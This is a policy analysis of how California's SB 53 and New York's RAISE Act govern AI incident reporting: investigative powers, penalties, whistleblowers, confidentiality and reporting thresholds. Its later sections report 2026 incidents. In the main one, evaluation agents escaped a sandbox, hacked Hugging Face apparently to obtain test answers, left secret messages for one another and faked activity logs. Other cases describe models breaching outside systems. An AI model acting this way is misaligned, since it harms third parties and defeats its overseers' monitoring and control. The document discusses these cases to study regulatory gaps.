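In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the Attorney General sue a business that engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, and issue subpoenas to establish the facts. The law defines "repeated" broadly, to include conduct that affects more than one person. A developer that hid two incidents would plausibly qualify, as would one that misled many customers with a single statement. A single unreported incident that affected nobody outside the company might not.

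New York subpoenas can reach documents and "other things", so they could plausibly cover logs and perhaps weights. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that Attorney General Letitia James served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June 2026 on behalf of 42 states. It was not a follow-up to an incident report, and it came a month before the Hugging Face break-in and more than six months before the RAISE Act takes effect.

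The superintendent of financial services, to whom the DFS office reports, can also subpoena witnesses and records under New York's Financial Services Law. That law mainly concerns banks, insurers and financial products, whereas the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and doesn't mention the superintendent's subpoena powers. The state could argue that these powers extend to any law the department administers. A developer could answer that it isn't a financial business and that the legislature gave enforcement over incidents to the Attorney General. Nobody can test either argument on a RAISE Act report until developers start filing them in 2027.

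Authorities elsewhere have opened inquiries under their own laws. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Singh reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that Iowa's Attorney General was leading a 15-state request for information and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. A developer that submitted a few lines to Cal OES may therefore have to give another authority a much longer account.

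### What a lawsuit adds

Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand evidence from the other through discovery. California's rules let a party inspect, copy, test or sample documents, objects and electronic data that the other side controls. The word "test" is important in AI cases because a judge could read it to let the state's experts run a model under the conditions of the incident, rather than only receive copies of files. New York's rules also allow testing.

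Judges can reject demands that are too burdensome and issue orders to protect trade secrets. In software cases, experts often read a company's source code on a secure computer that they can't copy from. A court could treat model weights similarly and let experts query the model without taking it off the premises.

Private plaintiffs have obtained some artifacts from OpenAI through discovery. In *The New York Times*'s federal copyright suit, the newspaper's lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on machines that the company provided. The court also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs with identifying details removed. Weights and checkpoints of an unreleased model are more sensitive than either, so the case is a limited precedent for demanding them, but it weakens any claim that a developer never has to disclose technical material.

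Bonta's case is the first that a state has brought over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It could become the first test of what a state can make a company disclose about a loss of control, but it may settle before any expert examines a model. Discovery also starts late, because the state must first know enough to accuse a company of breaking the law. By then, the company may have changed the setup or deleted the checkpoint that investigators need.

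### Penalties

A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it:

- fails to report a critical safety incident as required;
- fails to publish or send another document that the law requires;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- breaks its own safety framework.

In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. California's penalty depends on severity, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that hid three incidents would risk up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold and far less for the biggest developers, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine.

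The penalty for breaking a framework could affect what evidence is available about an incident. Each large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to preserve agent logs for a year, or to let an outside expert examine the cause of each incident, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it breaks that promise. However, the company doesn't have to promise either, and it can withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the modified framework with a justification within 30 days.

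SB 53 itself doesn't fine smaller frontier developers, but California's Unfair Competition Law might offer a way to penalise them. That law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, and failing to file a required report is arguably one. This use of the law appears to be untested.

Bonta is suing OpenAI partly under the same law. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, Xinhua reports, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But courts have some freedom in how they count violations, and could, for instance, count each person a statement misled. The state can also seek court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, as well as any profits from the alleged violations, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

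### False statements

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. As Davis Polk notes, New York's act provides no way to enforce the first ban against developers that aren't large. SB 53's penalty section has the same gap.

A false statement is excused only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable, so a sincere claim that no careful engineer would have made is not protected. If the developer in the March example told the state that a disk fault had corrupted its monitoring records without ever checking the disk, it could be liable even if it believed the claim.

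An Attorney General would have trouble proving this from the report alone. To show that the disk was fine, the state would need the records and probably the engineers' messages from that week, and it would need a subpoena or a lawsuit to get them. The ban discourages lying but doesn't give officials the evidence to detect it. It may even make reports less informative. Because the law doesn't require an explanation of the cause and a wrong one could bring a penalty, a lawyer reviewing a draft may well advise the company to leave the cause out.

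### What developers must keep

Both laws require developers to keep the unredacted information for five years when they redact a published framework or transparency report, but this is not a duty to preserve evidence. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

The rule covers only what the developer removed from those published documents. It doesn't cover incident reports, which developers send to the state in confidence under a different section. It also doesn't require developers to keep logs, prompts, training environments or checkpoints after an incident. Checkpoints of a large model take up a lot of storage, so a company might routinely delete them without meaning to hide anything.

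Other laws offer some protection against the loss of evidence. A company risks court sanctions if it destroys relevant evidence when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and knowingly destroying evidence can be a crime. But a developer that has just filed a short confidential report and received no reply from the state might honestly not expect a lawsuit. Its routine deletion schedule could then erase the evidence before an investigator knew to ask for it.

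### Reports from employees

An employee may know what a developer's report left out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who raise concerns, but it covers only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency and reporting rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

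Such an employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include Cal OES, the office that reviews incident reports. But the Attorney General may pass an employee's report to other state agencies, so a warning that the company's filing was misleading could reach Cal OES that way. Employees' reports, like incident reports, are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports with the identities removed.

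Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates on any investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

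These protections are of limited use for getting technical evidence. SB 53 protects "disclosing information" but doesn't specify whether an employee may copy logs or weights for the state, so an employee who copies them could face a claim that she stole trade secrets. She would probably help most by telling the Attorney General exactly what to subpoena. SB 53's own protections also don't mention contractors or former employees, whom California's expert panel now wants to include, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

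The RAISE Act has no equivalent to SB 53's whistleblower protections, but New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and individual contractors, so in that respect a contractor in New York may have better protection than one in California. But it doesn't require AI developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting process, and an employee must normally try to alert the employer before going to a public body.

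### Staff and rules in late 2026

Cal OES has not clearly disclosed how many people review AI incident reports or what training they have. The reporting portal is on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, next to an offer of free membership in a network that shares information on cyber threats with local governments. The centre's staff are therefore probably well equipped to analyse evidence of a break-in, but judging whether a reinforcement-learning environment taught a model to cheat takes a different skill.

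Cal OES shows some signs of gaining that expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the agency. But the companies are hiring from the same small group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-writer and a leader of the Governor's original working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, is now at OpenAI. The guide, published in November 2026, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

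Newsom asked Cal OES and one other agency for AI safety recommendations in September, CalMatters reported, but a four-person panel of experts he had convened wrote them. A panel like that can work for a policy paper with a deadline, but it would be harder to use for an incident report that arrives on a Friday evening and may contain trade secrets.

New York has a better way to pay for specialists. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to cover the DFS office's costs, while SB 53 gives Cal OES no similar funding. These payments make the DFS office less dependent on the state budget, but because so few companies pay, each will have a strong interest in how much the office spends.

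The DFS office must normally take public comment before it adopts a rule, usually for at least 60 days. Unless it had proposed a rule by the beginning of November 2026 or used an emergency procedure, it could not have one in place by 1 January 2027. The first developers to report in New York may therefore have to supply only the four items in the act.

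## The view that short confidential reports serve the laws' purpose

On this view, the legislatures asked for a prompt warning to officials that something dangerous has happened, and someone else can explain the incident later. If that is a report's purpose, four items may be enough, and the gaps in the officials' powers matter less. Judging the reports by how well they explain an incident would therefore be a mistake.

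The case for this view rests on the laws' findings and on two reports by researchers who helped shape California's approach. Some parts of the case have much stronger evidence than others, and neither research report supports every part of the four-item form.

### Warning the authorities

SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), call timely reporting "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed" of risks to public safety. California's legislators wanted the government to be able to "monitor, assess, and respond" if dangerous capabilities emerged. New York's legislators copied most of this passage, but the New York State Senate's text keeps only "monitor" from that list. Neither legislature mentions finding out why a model failed.

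Public health offers good evidence that a report can be valuable without establishing a cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes among its examples the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports of illness after vaccination without requiring proof that the vaccine caused it. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. Federal health officials recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and more infants would have been at risk if they had waited for proof. Further studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

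But the VAERS form has fields for the vaccine the patient received, its manufacturer and its lot number, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a developer to name the model. If a company reports in March that one of its models falsified monitoring records, and reports something similar in June, officials can't tell whether the same model did it twice unless the company volunteers the names. Health officials could also study the vaccine using hospital records, without relying on the manufacturer. The states have no comparable source of evidence about a model that only its developer can run.

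The need for a quick warning is therefore a good reason to omit the cause from a first report, but not to omit the model's name.

### Building evidence for later rules

Incident reports could also help lawmakers decide what to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues describe reporting systems as a way to start regulating without necessarily imposing further requirements on companies. Officials collect incident reports from developers and users, learn which harms actually occur, and can then judge whether existing law already covers them.

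Ziosi and colleagues make a similar argument in *Trust but Verify*, their guide to implementing SB 53. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while knowledge is limited. It lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them (the "trust" part), and the government checks what they say (the "verify" part).

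The guide's recommendations on incidents are not a defence of the four-item report. The guide describes how officials triage incident information, or sort it by importance, as an early choice that will affect California's risk management for years. It also says California will need to ensure the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". Officials can't do much triage with a report that omits how many people were hurt and whether the model is still running. The guide calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says it should not be the final one.

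Evidence also has to reach the people who write the rules. Johnson reported that even legislators may receive incident reports with redactions to hide what companies call trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. Bommasani and colleagues anticipated that companies might disclose information and nothing would change, a problem some scholars call "transparency washing". To address it, they proposed public disclosure and a concrete plan for using what companies disclose. SB 53 provides for an anonymised annual summary of incident reports but no plan for using them.

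The events of 2026 also give the argument little support. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), Newsom's September order on strengthening the state's AI laws followed incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which California had not considered reportable. The evidence that prompted the state's biggest rethink since SB 53 therefore came mostly from outside the reporting system. SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months, so it may be too early to conclude that the reports won't inform policy. But lawmakers will learn slowly from a system that misses the incidents they most want to discuss.

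The "verify" part is also incomplete. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California has since begun to build an auditing system. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent assessments and a registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. His order that month sought recommendations on having independent bodies verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, but it did not list incident reports.

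### Speed

A developer usually can't write a detailed analysis of an AI failure in 72 hours, because engineers may still be trying to stop the model and find out which systems it reached. Testing whether a particular stage of training caused the behaviour could take weeks, especially if they have to retrain the model. If a law required a full explanation within three days, developers would file late reports or make bad guesses.

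This is a strong argument for a short first report, but it doesn't explain why a second one should be optional. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, sets the same 72-hour limit for reporting major cyberattacks. It also requires companies to update their reports when they learn substantial new information, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave updates optional.

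The argument also fits New York better than California. California's 15-day deadline is late for a warning, and it gives a developer time to establish at least which model was involved and what permissions it had. The state's 24-hour emergency rule covers too few incidents to make up for the delay. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that this rule enables California's government to mount a rapid emergency response. However, a developer might comply by telling only the local police.

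California's longer deadline seems to owe more to politics than to how quickly officials need to know. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the law dropped contentious parts of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, including a 72-hour deadline. New York nearly chose a longer deadline too. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed allowing 15 days and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. Legislative leaders held out for 72 hours and the "reasonable belief" test, which is much closer to what a warning system needs.

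### Candour

People may tell officials more if they know the public won't read their reports. Bommasani and colleagues note that some reporting systems use confidentiality to encourage reports, such as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and near misses. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so confidential reporting can work.

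Confidentiality is only part of the reason pilots use the aviation reporting system. The FAA moved the system to NASA in the 1970s because pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

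SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep incident reports from journalists and competitors but don't protect developers from being punished over what they report. In either state, the office that receives a report may pass it on to officials who can sue. The exemptions from public records requests also don't clearly stop a plaintiff in a lawsuit from demanding the developer's own copy. By contrast, the 2022 federal law on cyberattack reporting bars regulators from acting against a company on the basis of information they obtained solely through its report, and it keeps the report out of evidence in court.

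New York offers one modest reassurance to companies that report incidents. Section 1427 of the RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so reporting an incident doesn't mean accepting blame. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI states more directly that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues say this principle encourages companies to share information quickly, but they offer no measurements to support this.

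The limited evidence from AI companies suggests that confidentiality isn't enough to ensure candid reporting. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep what developers send them confidential. Even so, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. If so, defining the duty more clearly would encourage candour more than another promise of confidentiality would.

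California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged about three times as many losses of control to investigators as it had made public. That would fit the idea that companies are more candid in private, but OpenAI was answering subpoenas at the time, so its disclosures are weak evidence of what a company would volunteer.

SB 53's justification for confidentiality doesn't mention candour. The idea that confidentiality makes developers' reports fuller is still a guess. Reports have only four required items, so a frank developer and a guarded one could file nearly identical reports.

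### Security

A state office that collected model weights and details of unfixed software flaws would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign governments. Anyone who stole a description of how an agent broke into a company's servers might be able to repeat the attack.

Governments have failed to protect sensitive information before. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that held chemical plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities, though the agency found no evidence that they had copied the data. In 2022, California's Department of Justice accidentally exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns.

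The danger varies greatly with the type of information. It is a very good reason not to put model weights on a state server, and a reasonable argument for delaying the details of a software flaw until the affected companies have fixed it. It hardly applies to the name of a model, the date its developer discovered the problem or the number of people hurt.

Bommasani and colleagues similarly think companies can give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government can assure them that its security is good. They also reject "security through obscurity", the hope that a flaw is safe as long as few people know about it, and recommend warning those who can fix a flaw before publishing the details. Their position supports keeping some reports from the public, but it gives little reason to keep reports so short. Officials could also examine the most dangerous material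 on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

### Cost

A short form is easy to fill in and quick to read. Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure in general need not cost much, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They recommend that governments keep costs down by providing a good reporting interface, reducing duplicate reports and focusing on information that officials can act on.

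That reasoning also weakens the case for short reports. If a company has already investigated an incident, sending the state its conclusions takes little extra work. Even a new investigation would be affordable for a large developer, though a much heavier burden for a startup with no revenue. If ten engineers, each costing the company $500,000 a year, spent a month on one incident, the bill would be about $420,000, or less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

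The better argument for short reports is that the state needs fewer resources to process them. Bommasani and colleagues say that designers of a reporting system must weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. Cal OES has no dedicated funding for processing reports, and an office without specialists could make little use of long technical submissions. But under the current definition, developers might report only one or two incidents a year to Cal OES. It would face a serious backlog only if the state widened the definition considerably or the public submitted many reports.

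### One national report

Some companies and investors accept the need for reports but would rather send them to one federal office than to several states. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said "we need the federal government to lead in governing the national AI market" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). OpenAI welcomed SB 53 as a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". The Future of Privacy Forum also warned of a patchwork of state requirements.

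The burden of duplicate reports is small so far, since California and New York define incidents in the same words and require the same four items. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said it created "a unified benchmark" with California, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. But the deadlines already differ, Illinois has a similar law, and California is considering a wider definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that states and countries disagree on key definitions and scope. A company could eventually spend the first hours of an emergency working out which governments count the event as an incident.

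A national office would also be better placed to spot patterns across companies and could more easily draw on intelligence agencies. The proposal's main weakness is that no such office exists. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as filling a void that Congress had left, and a year later Random Lengths News reported that there was still no federal law requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

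### How a federal standard could replace the state report

Both state laws already allow for a single national report by letting the state offices designate a federal standard. A developer that wants to use the federal standard must declare this to the state office, and it violates state law if it then falls short of that standard. The standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and the office must withdraw the designation if the standard later becomes too weak to qualify.

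A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become enforceable. If a federal agency published guidance on reporting AI incidents and California designated it, a large developer that chose to follow it and then failed to report could face a state penalty of up to $1 million. But neither office has to designate anything. New York might also refuse a standard that California accepted. For example, a 15-day federal deadline would match California's but would be hard to call equivalent to New York's 72 hours.

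New York would still receive a copy of each federal report (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), but California might receive nothing. California's annual summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it would leave out incidents reported only to the federal government. If the purpose is early warning, New York's version is the better design because it still warns the state and gives companies most of the benefit of a single report.

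### Pre-emption in late 2026

Under the designation process, a federal standard can replace the state report only if it is equivalent. Congress could instead pre-empt the state laws, overriding them with federal law, without creating any reporting duty.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, was an attempt to displace state AI laws. It directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, which is the instruction closest to what supporters of a single report want.

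An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Zhang and colleagues write that state AI laws like these generally can't be pre-empted without an act of Congress. A federal agency can sometimes override state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that a communications regulator has such powers over AI developers. SB 53 expressly gives way to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

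As of late November 2026, no federal law appeared to block the states' incident reporting requirements. A House bill that would bar state laws on model development for three years was still a draft. Whether it would stop incident reports would depend on its final wording, since requiring a company to report failures doesn't regulate how it builds models. CalMatters judged in September that federal regulation was unlikely while Trump wanted to speed up AI development. For now, developers have to plan on reporting to the states.

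### What a warning can't prove

The health agencies that run VAERS tell users that a report alone doesn't show that a vaccine caused an illness. Opponents of vaccination have often ignored this and presented the number of reported deaths as the number of people killed by vaccines.

Readers could easily make the same mistake with AI incidents. If Cal OES's first annual summary lists three cases of deception, that will mean that developers classified three events that way and an official reviewed their reports, not that training made those models deceptive. Similarly, if a developer blames a badly configured test environment and Cal OES files the report without comment, the company can't fairly claim that the state has cleared its training methods. Anyone who defends short reports because a warning needn't establish the cause has to accept that nobody can later cite those reports as proof of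 one.

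## The view that the duty to report starts too late

Critics of SB 53 and the RAISE Act argue that the duty to report starts too late. A warning is most useful while there is still time to prevent harm, but three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require someone to have suffered harm already. The fourth, deception of the developer, can cover a near miss, but it has so many conditions that few near misses will meet them all.

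In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that if developers only report mass casualties or enormous damage, officials will learn nothing they couldn't get from the news. That is a little unfair, since the laws also cover a loss of control that injures one person, and the public might never hear that an AI model was involved. But their main point holds for thefts of model weights and for losses of control that hurt nobody. They want both to be reportable even when they cause no harm. Illinois has copied the definition, so three states now have the same gap.

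### What researchers found when they compared the rules

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a paper from a July 2026 workshop on AI governance, compares how regulators and independent groups define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents. It found that official definitions mostly require actual harm, while some public databases also accept near misses. Established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but the paper found no widely used equivalent for AI. Because it reviews rules and practices, it can't be used to estimate how many dangerous near misses developers have not disclosed.

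Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They applied it to ten documented incidents, asking at which step each would have raised an alarm and what evidence people had at the time. They also changed details of the incidents to see when the answer changed.

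The flowchart classified five of the ten incidents as needing international coordination and two as worth an alert to other countries, and it discarded the other three. One of the two alerts concerned a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. Little harm had resulted, but the damage could have been severe if someone had exploited the flaw. The incident qualified under a criterion for near misses, and a rule that required harm would have missed it. However, the flowchart discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves classed as a near miss, so a near-miss criterion doesn't guarantee that the rules will catch every worrying case.

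The researchers tested their own flowchart on the ten incidents but did not apply SB 53 to them. Their criticism of SB 53 is based on its text and mistakenly relies in part on the wider Labor Code definition, which includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. The reporting duty doesn't cover those thefts, so using the correct definition strengthens their case.

Gomez and colleagues would require a warning before any harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. A theft of model weights can easily meet all three. The researchers base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads.

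### Wider definitions that lawmakers gave up

California's legislators considered a wider duty before they passed SB 53. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added the condition that a theft of weights or a loss of control must result in "death or bodily injury". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill, though that doesn't show who asked for this change.

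New York gave up more. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to report "safety incidents". These included casualties or damage large enough to count as "critical harm". They also included four kinds of event that needed no harm at all, as long as the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
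- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes the old definition as tied to the critical-harm thresholds. That is true of the definition's first part, but the paper leaves out the four kinds of near miss, which are the main reason critics prefer the old text. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used almost the same list.

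The old wording still required a judgement about risk, and people could have argued over what "demonstrable evidence" meant. But it did not require a developer to show deception, and it had no exception for evaluations. If New York had kept it, it would have taken effect in March 2026, four months before the incident that made the question urgent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the AI agents being tested to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable, unreleased model.

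The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The dates may differ because the longer period includes the agents' first actions on the open internet. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

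Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own evaluation on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. For several days, therefore, neither company knew that the attack came from OpenAI's evaluation, although OpenAI had the evidence. A duty to report that starts when the developer discovers an incident can't help during such a gap, however low the threshold is.

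Critics who say the duty starts too late have in mind earlier signs of trouble like those at OpenAI. The company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, Mission Local reported. The day before it admitted responsibility for the break-in, it also disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

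### Was the break-in reportable?

Three of the four kinds of event are easy to rule out on the public evidence:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** No public account describes anyone stealing or altering a frontier model's weights, and nobody was physically hurt.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight is on the list of catastrophic risks. But this one caused no known injuries, and nobody has suggested damage close to $1 billion.
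- **Loss of control.** Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents. The clause still doesn't apply, because it requires a death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception of the developer, where the answer is much less clear.

The agents must first have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deceptive, and in July Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By late August, outside investigators had found that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. It is still unclear whether the agents meant to mislead OpenAI's monitors or only the program that scored the test.

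The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception covers only that kind of evaluation. It also applies only to the deception clause, so an injury caused during an evaluation could still be reportable. KQED therefore overstated the exception when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test invites deception because hacking usually involves deceiving someone, but OpenAI didn't ask the agents to deceive it.

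Finally, the agents' behaviour must have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet. The break-in cost little money and injured nobody, so it was far from an event with 50 casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk a little. But the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both at once. If OpenAI hadn't expected this, the break-in showed that the risk was higher than the company had believed.

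On the evidence available by September, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI to file a report, but another could have defended not filing one, mainly because of the last condition.

### What the state concluded

California officials were more definite. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a joint Assembly committee hearing on AI and cybersecurity that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark specifies which condition the break-in failed to meet.

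Snow spoke more than two weeks before the outside investigators published their evidence of faked logs. The committees' background paper described reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out the deception clause, the only one that could plausibly have applied.

OpenAI was more cautious than the state. Its representative, John Lindsay, told the same hearing that he couldn't definitively classify the break-in under the law until the company had finished its investigation, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). If the break-in qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the 15-day deadline was 4 August, six days before he spoke. A developer that needs a long investigation to decide whether an event is reportable can easily miss the deadline.

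Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She mistakenly applied the threshold for catastrophic risk to loss of control, which is reportable if it injures even one person. Her criticism still holds, because a cyberattack can do enormous damage without injuring anyone.

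The break-in would have been much easier to classify under New York's original text, because the agents had acted on their own in a way no user requested and OpenAI's technical controls had failed. The company would still have had to decide whether this was demonstrable evidence of increased risk, but it could have skipped the arguments about deception and evaluations.

### The other incidents of 2026

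On 30 July, Anthropic reported three breaches in which a Claude model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems during the company's hacking tests. It found them by reviewing about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's announcement. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, although the model was told in its prompt that it had none. The organisations' names closely resembled those of the fictional targets in the tests.

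None of the three cases seems reportable. Nobody was hurt, and Guru's account includes nothing that looks like an attempt to deceive Anthropic. She said the models believed they were still in an exercise. She also said one of them was not a frontier model. If she meant that in the legal sense, that model's breach would have fallen outside the reporting duty even if it had injured someone.

Anthropic's review is good evidence that early disclosure helps. The Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches went back as far as April, so they had gone unnoticed for months, but Anthropic found them within nine days of OpenAI's public statement. A confidential report to Cal OES might not have had the same effect, because SB 53 doesn't list other developers among those the office may send reports to. For a lower threshold to bring the same benefit, the state would also need a way to warn other companies.

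After OpenAI learned of a June 2026 breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited weeks to tell the government. Neither state's definition of a critical safety incident would cover such a breach unless it led to physical harm or the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the other conditions. If the breach had been reportable in California, OpenAI would have had to report it to Cal OES, but neither state's law requires a developer to tell an incident's victim or a foreign government.

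In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. The public learned of it about four months after it happened. Mission Local noted that SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. Meta has also disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

Cal OES does not appear to have published the number of incident reports it has received, so nobody outside the government knows how often developers have used the system. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first official count should appear in Cal OES's first annual summary.

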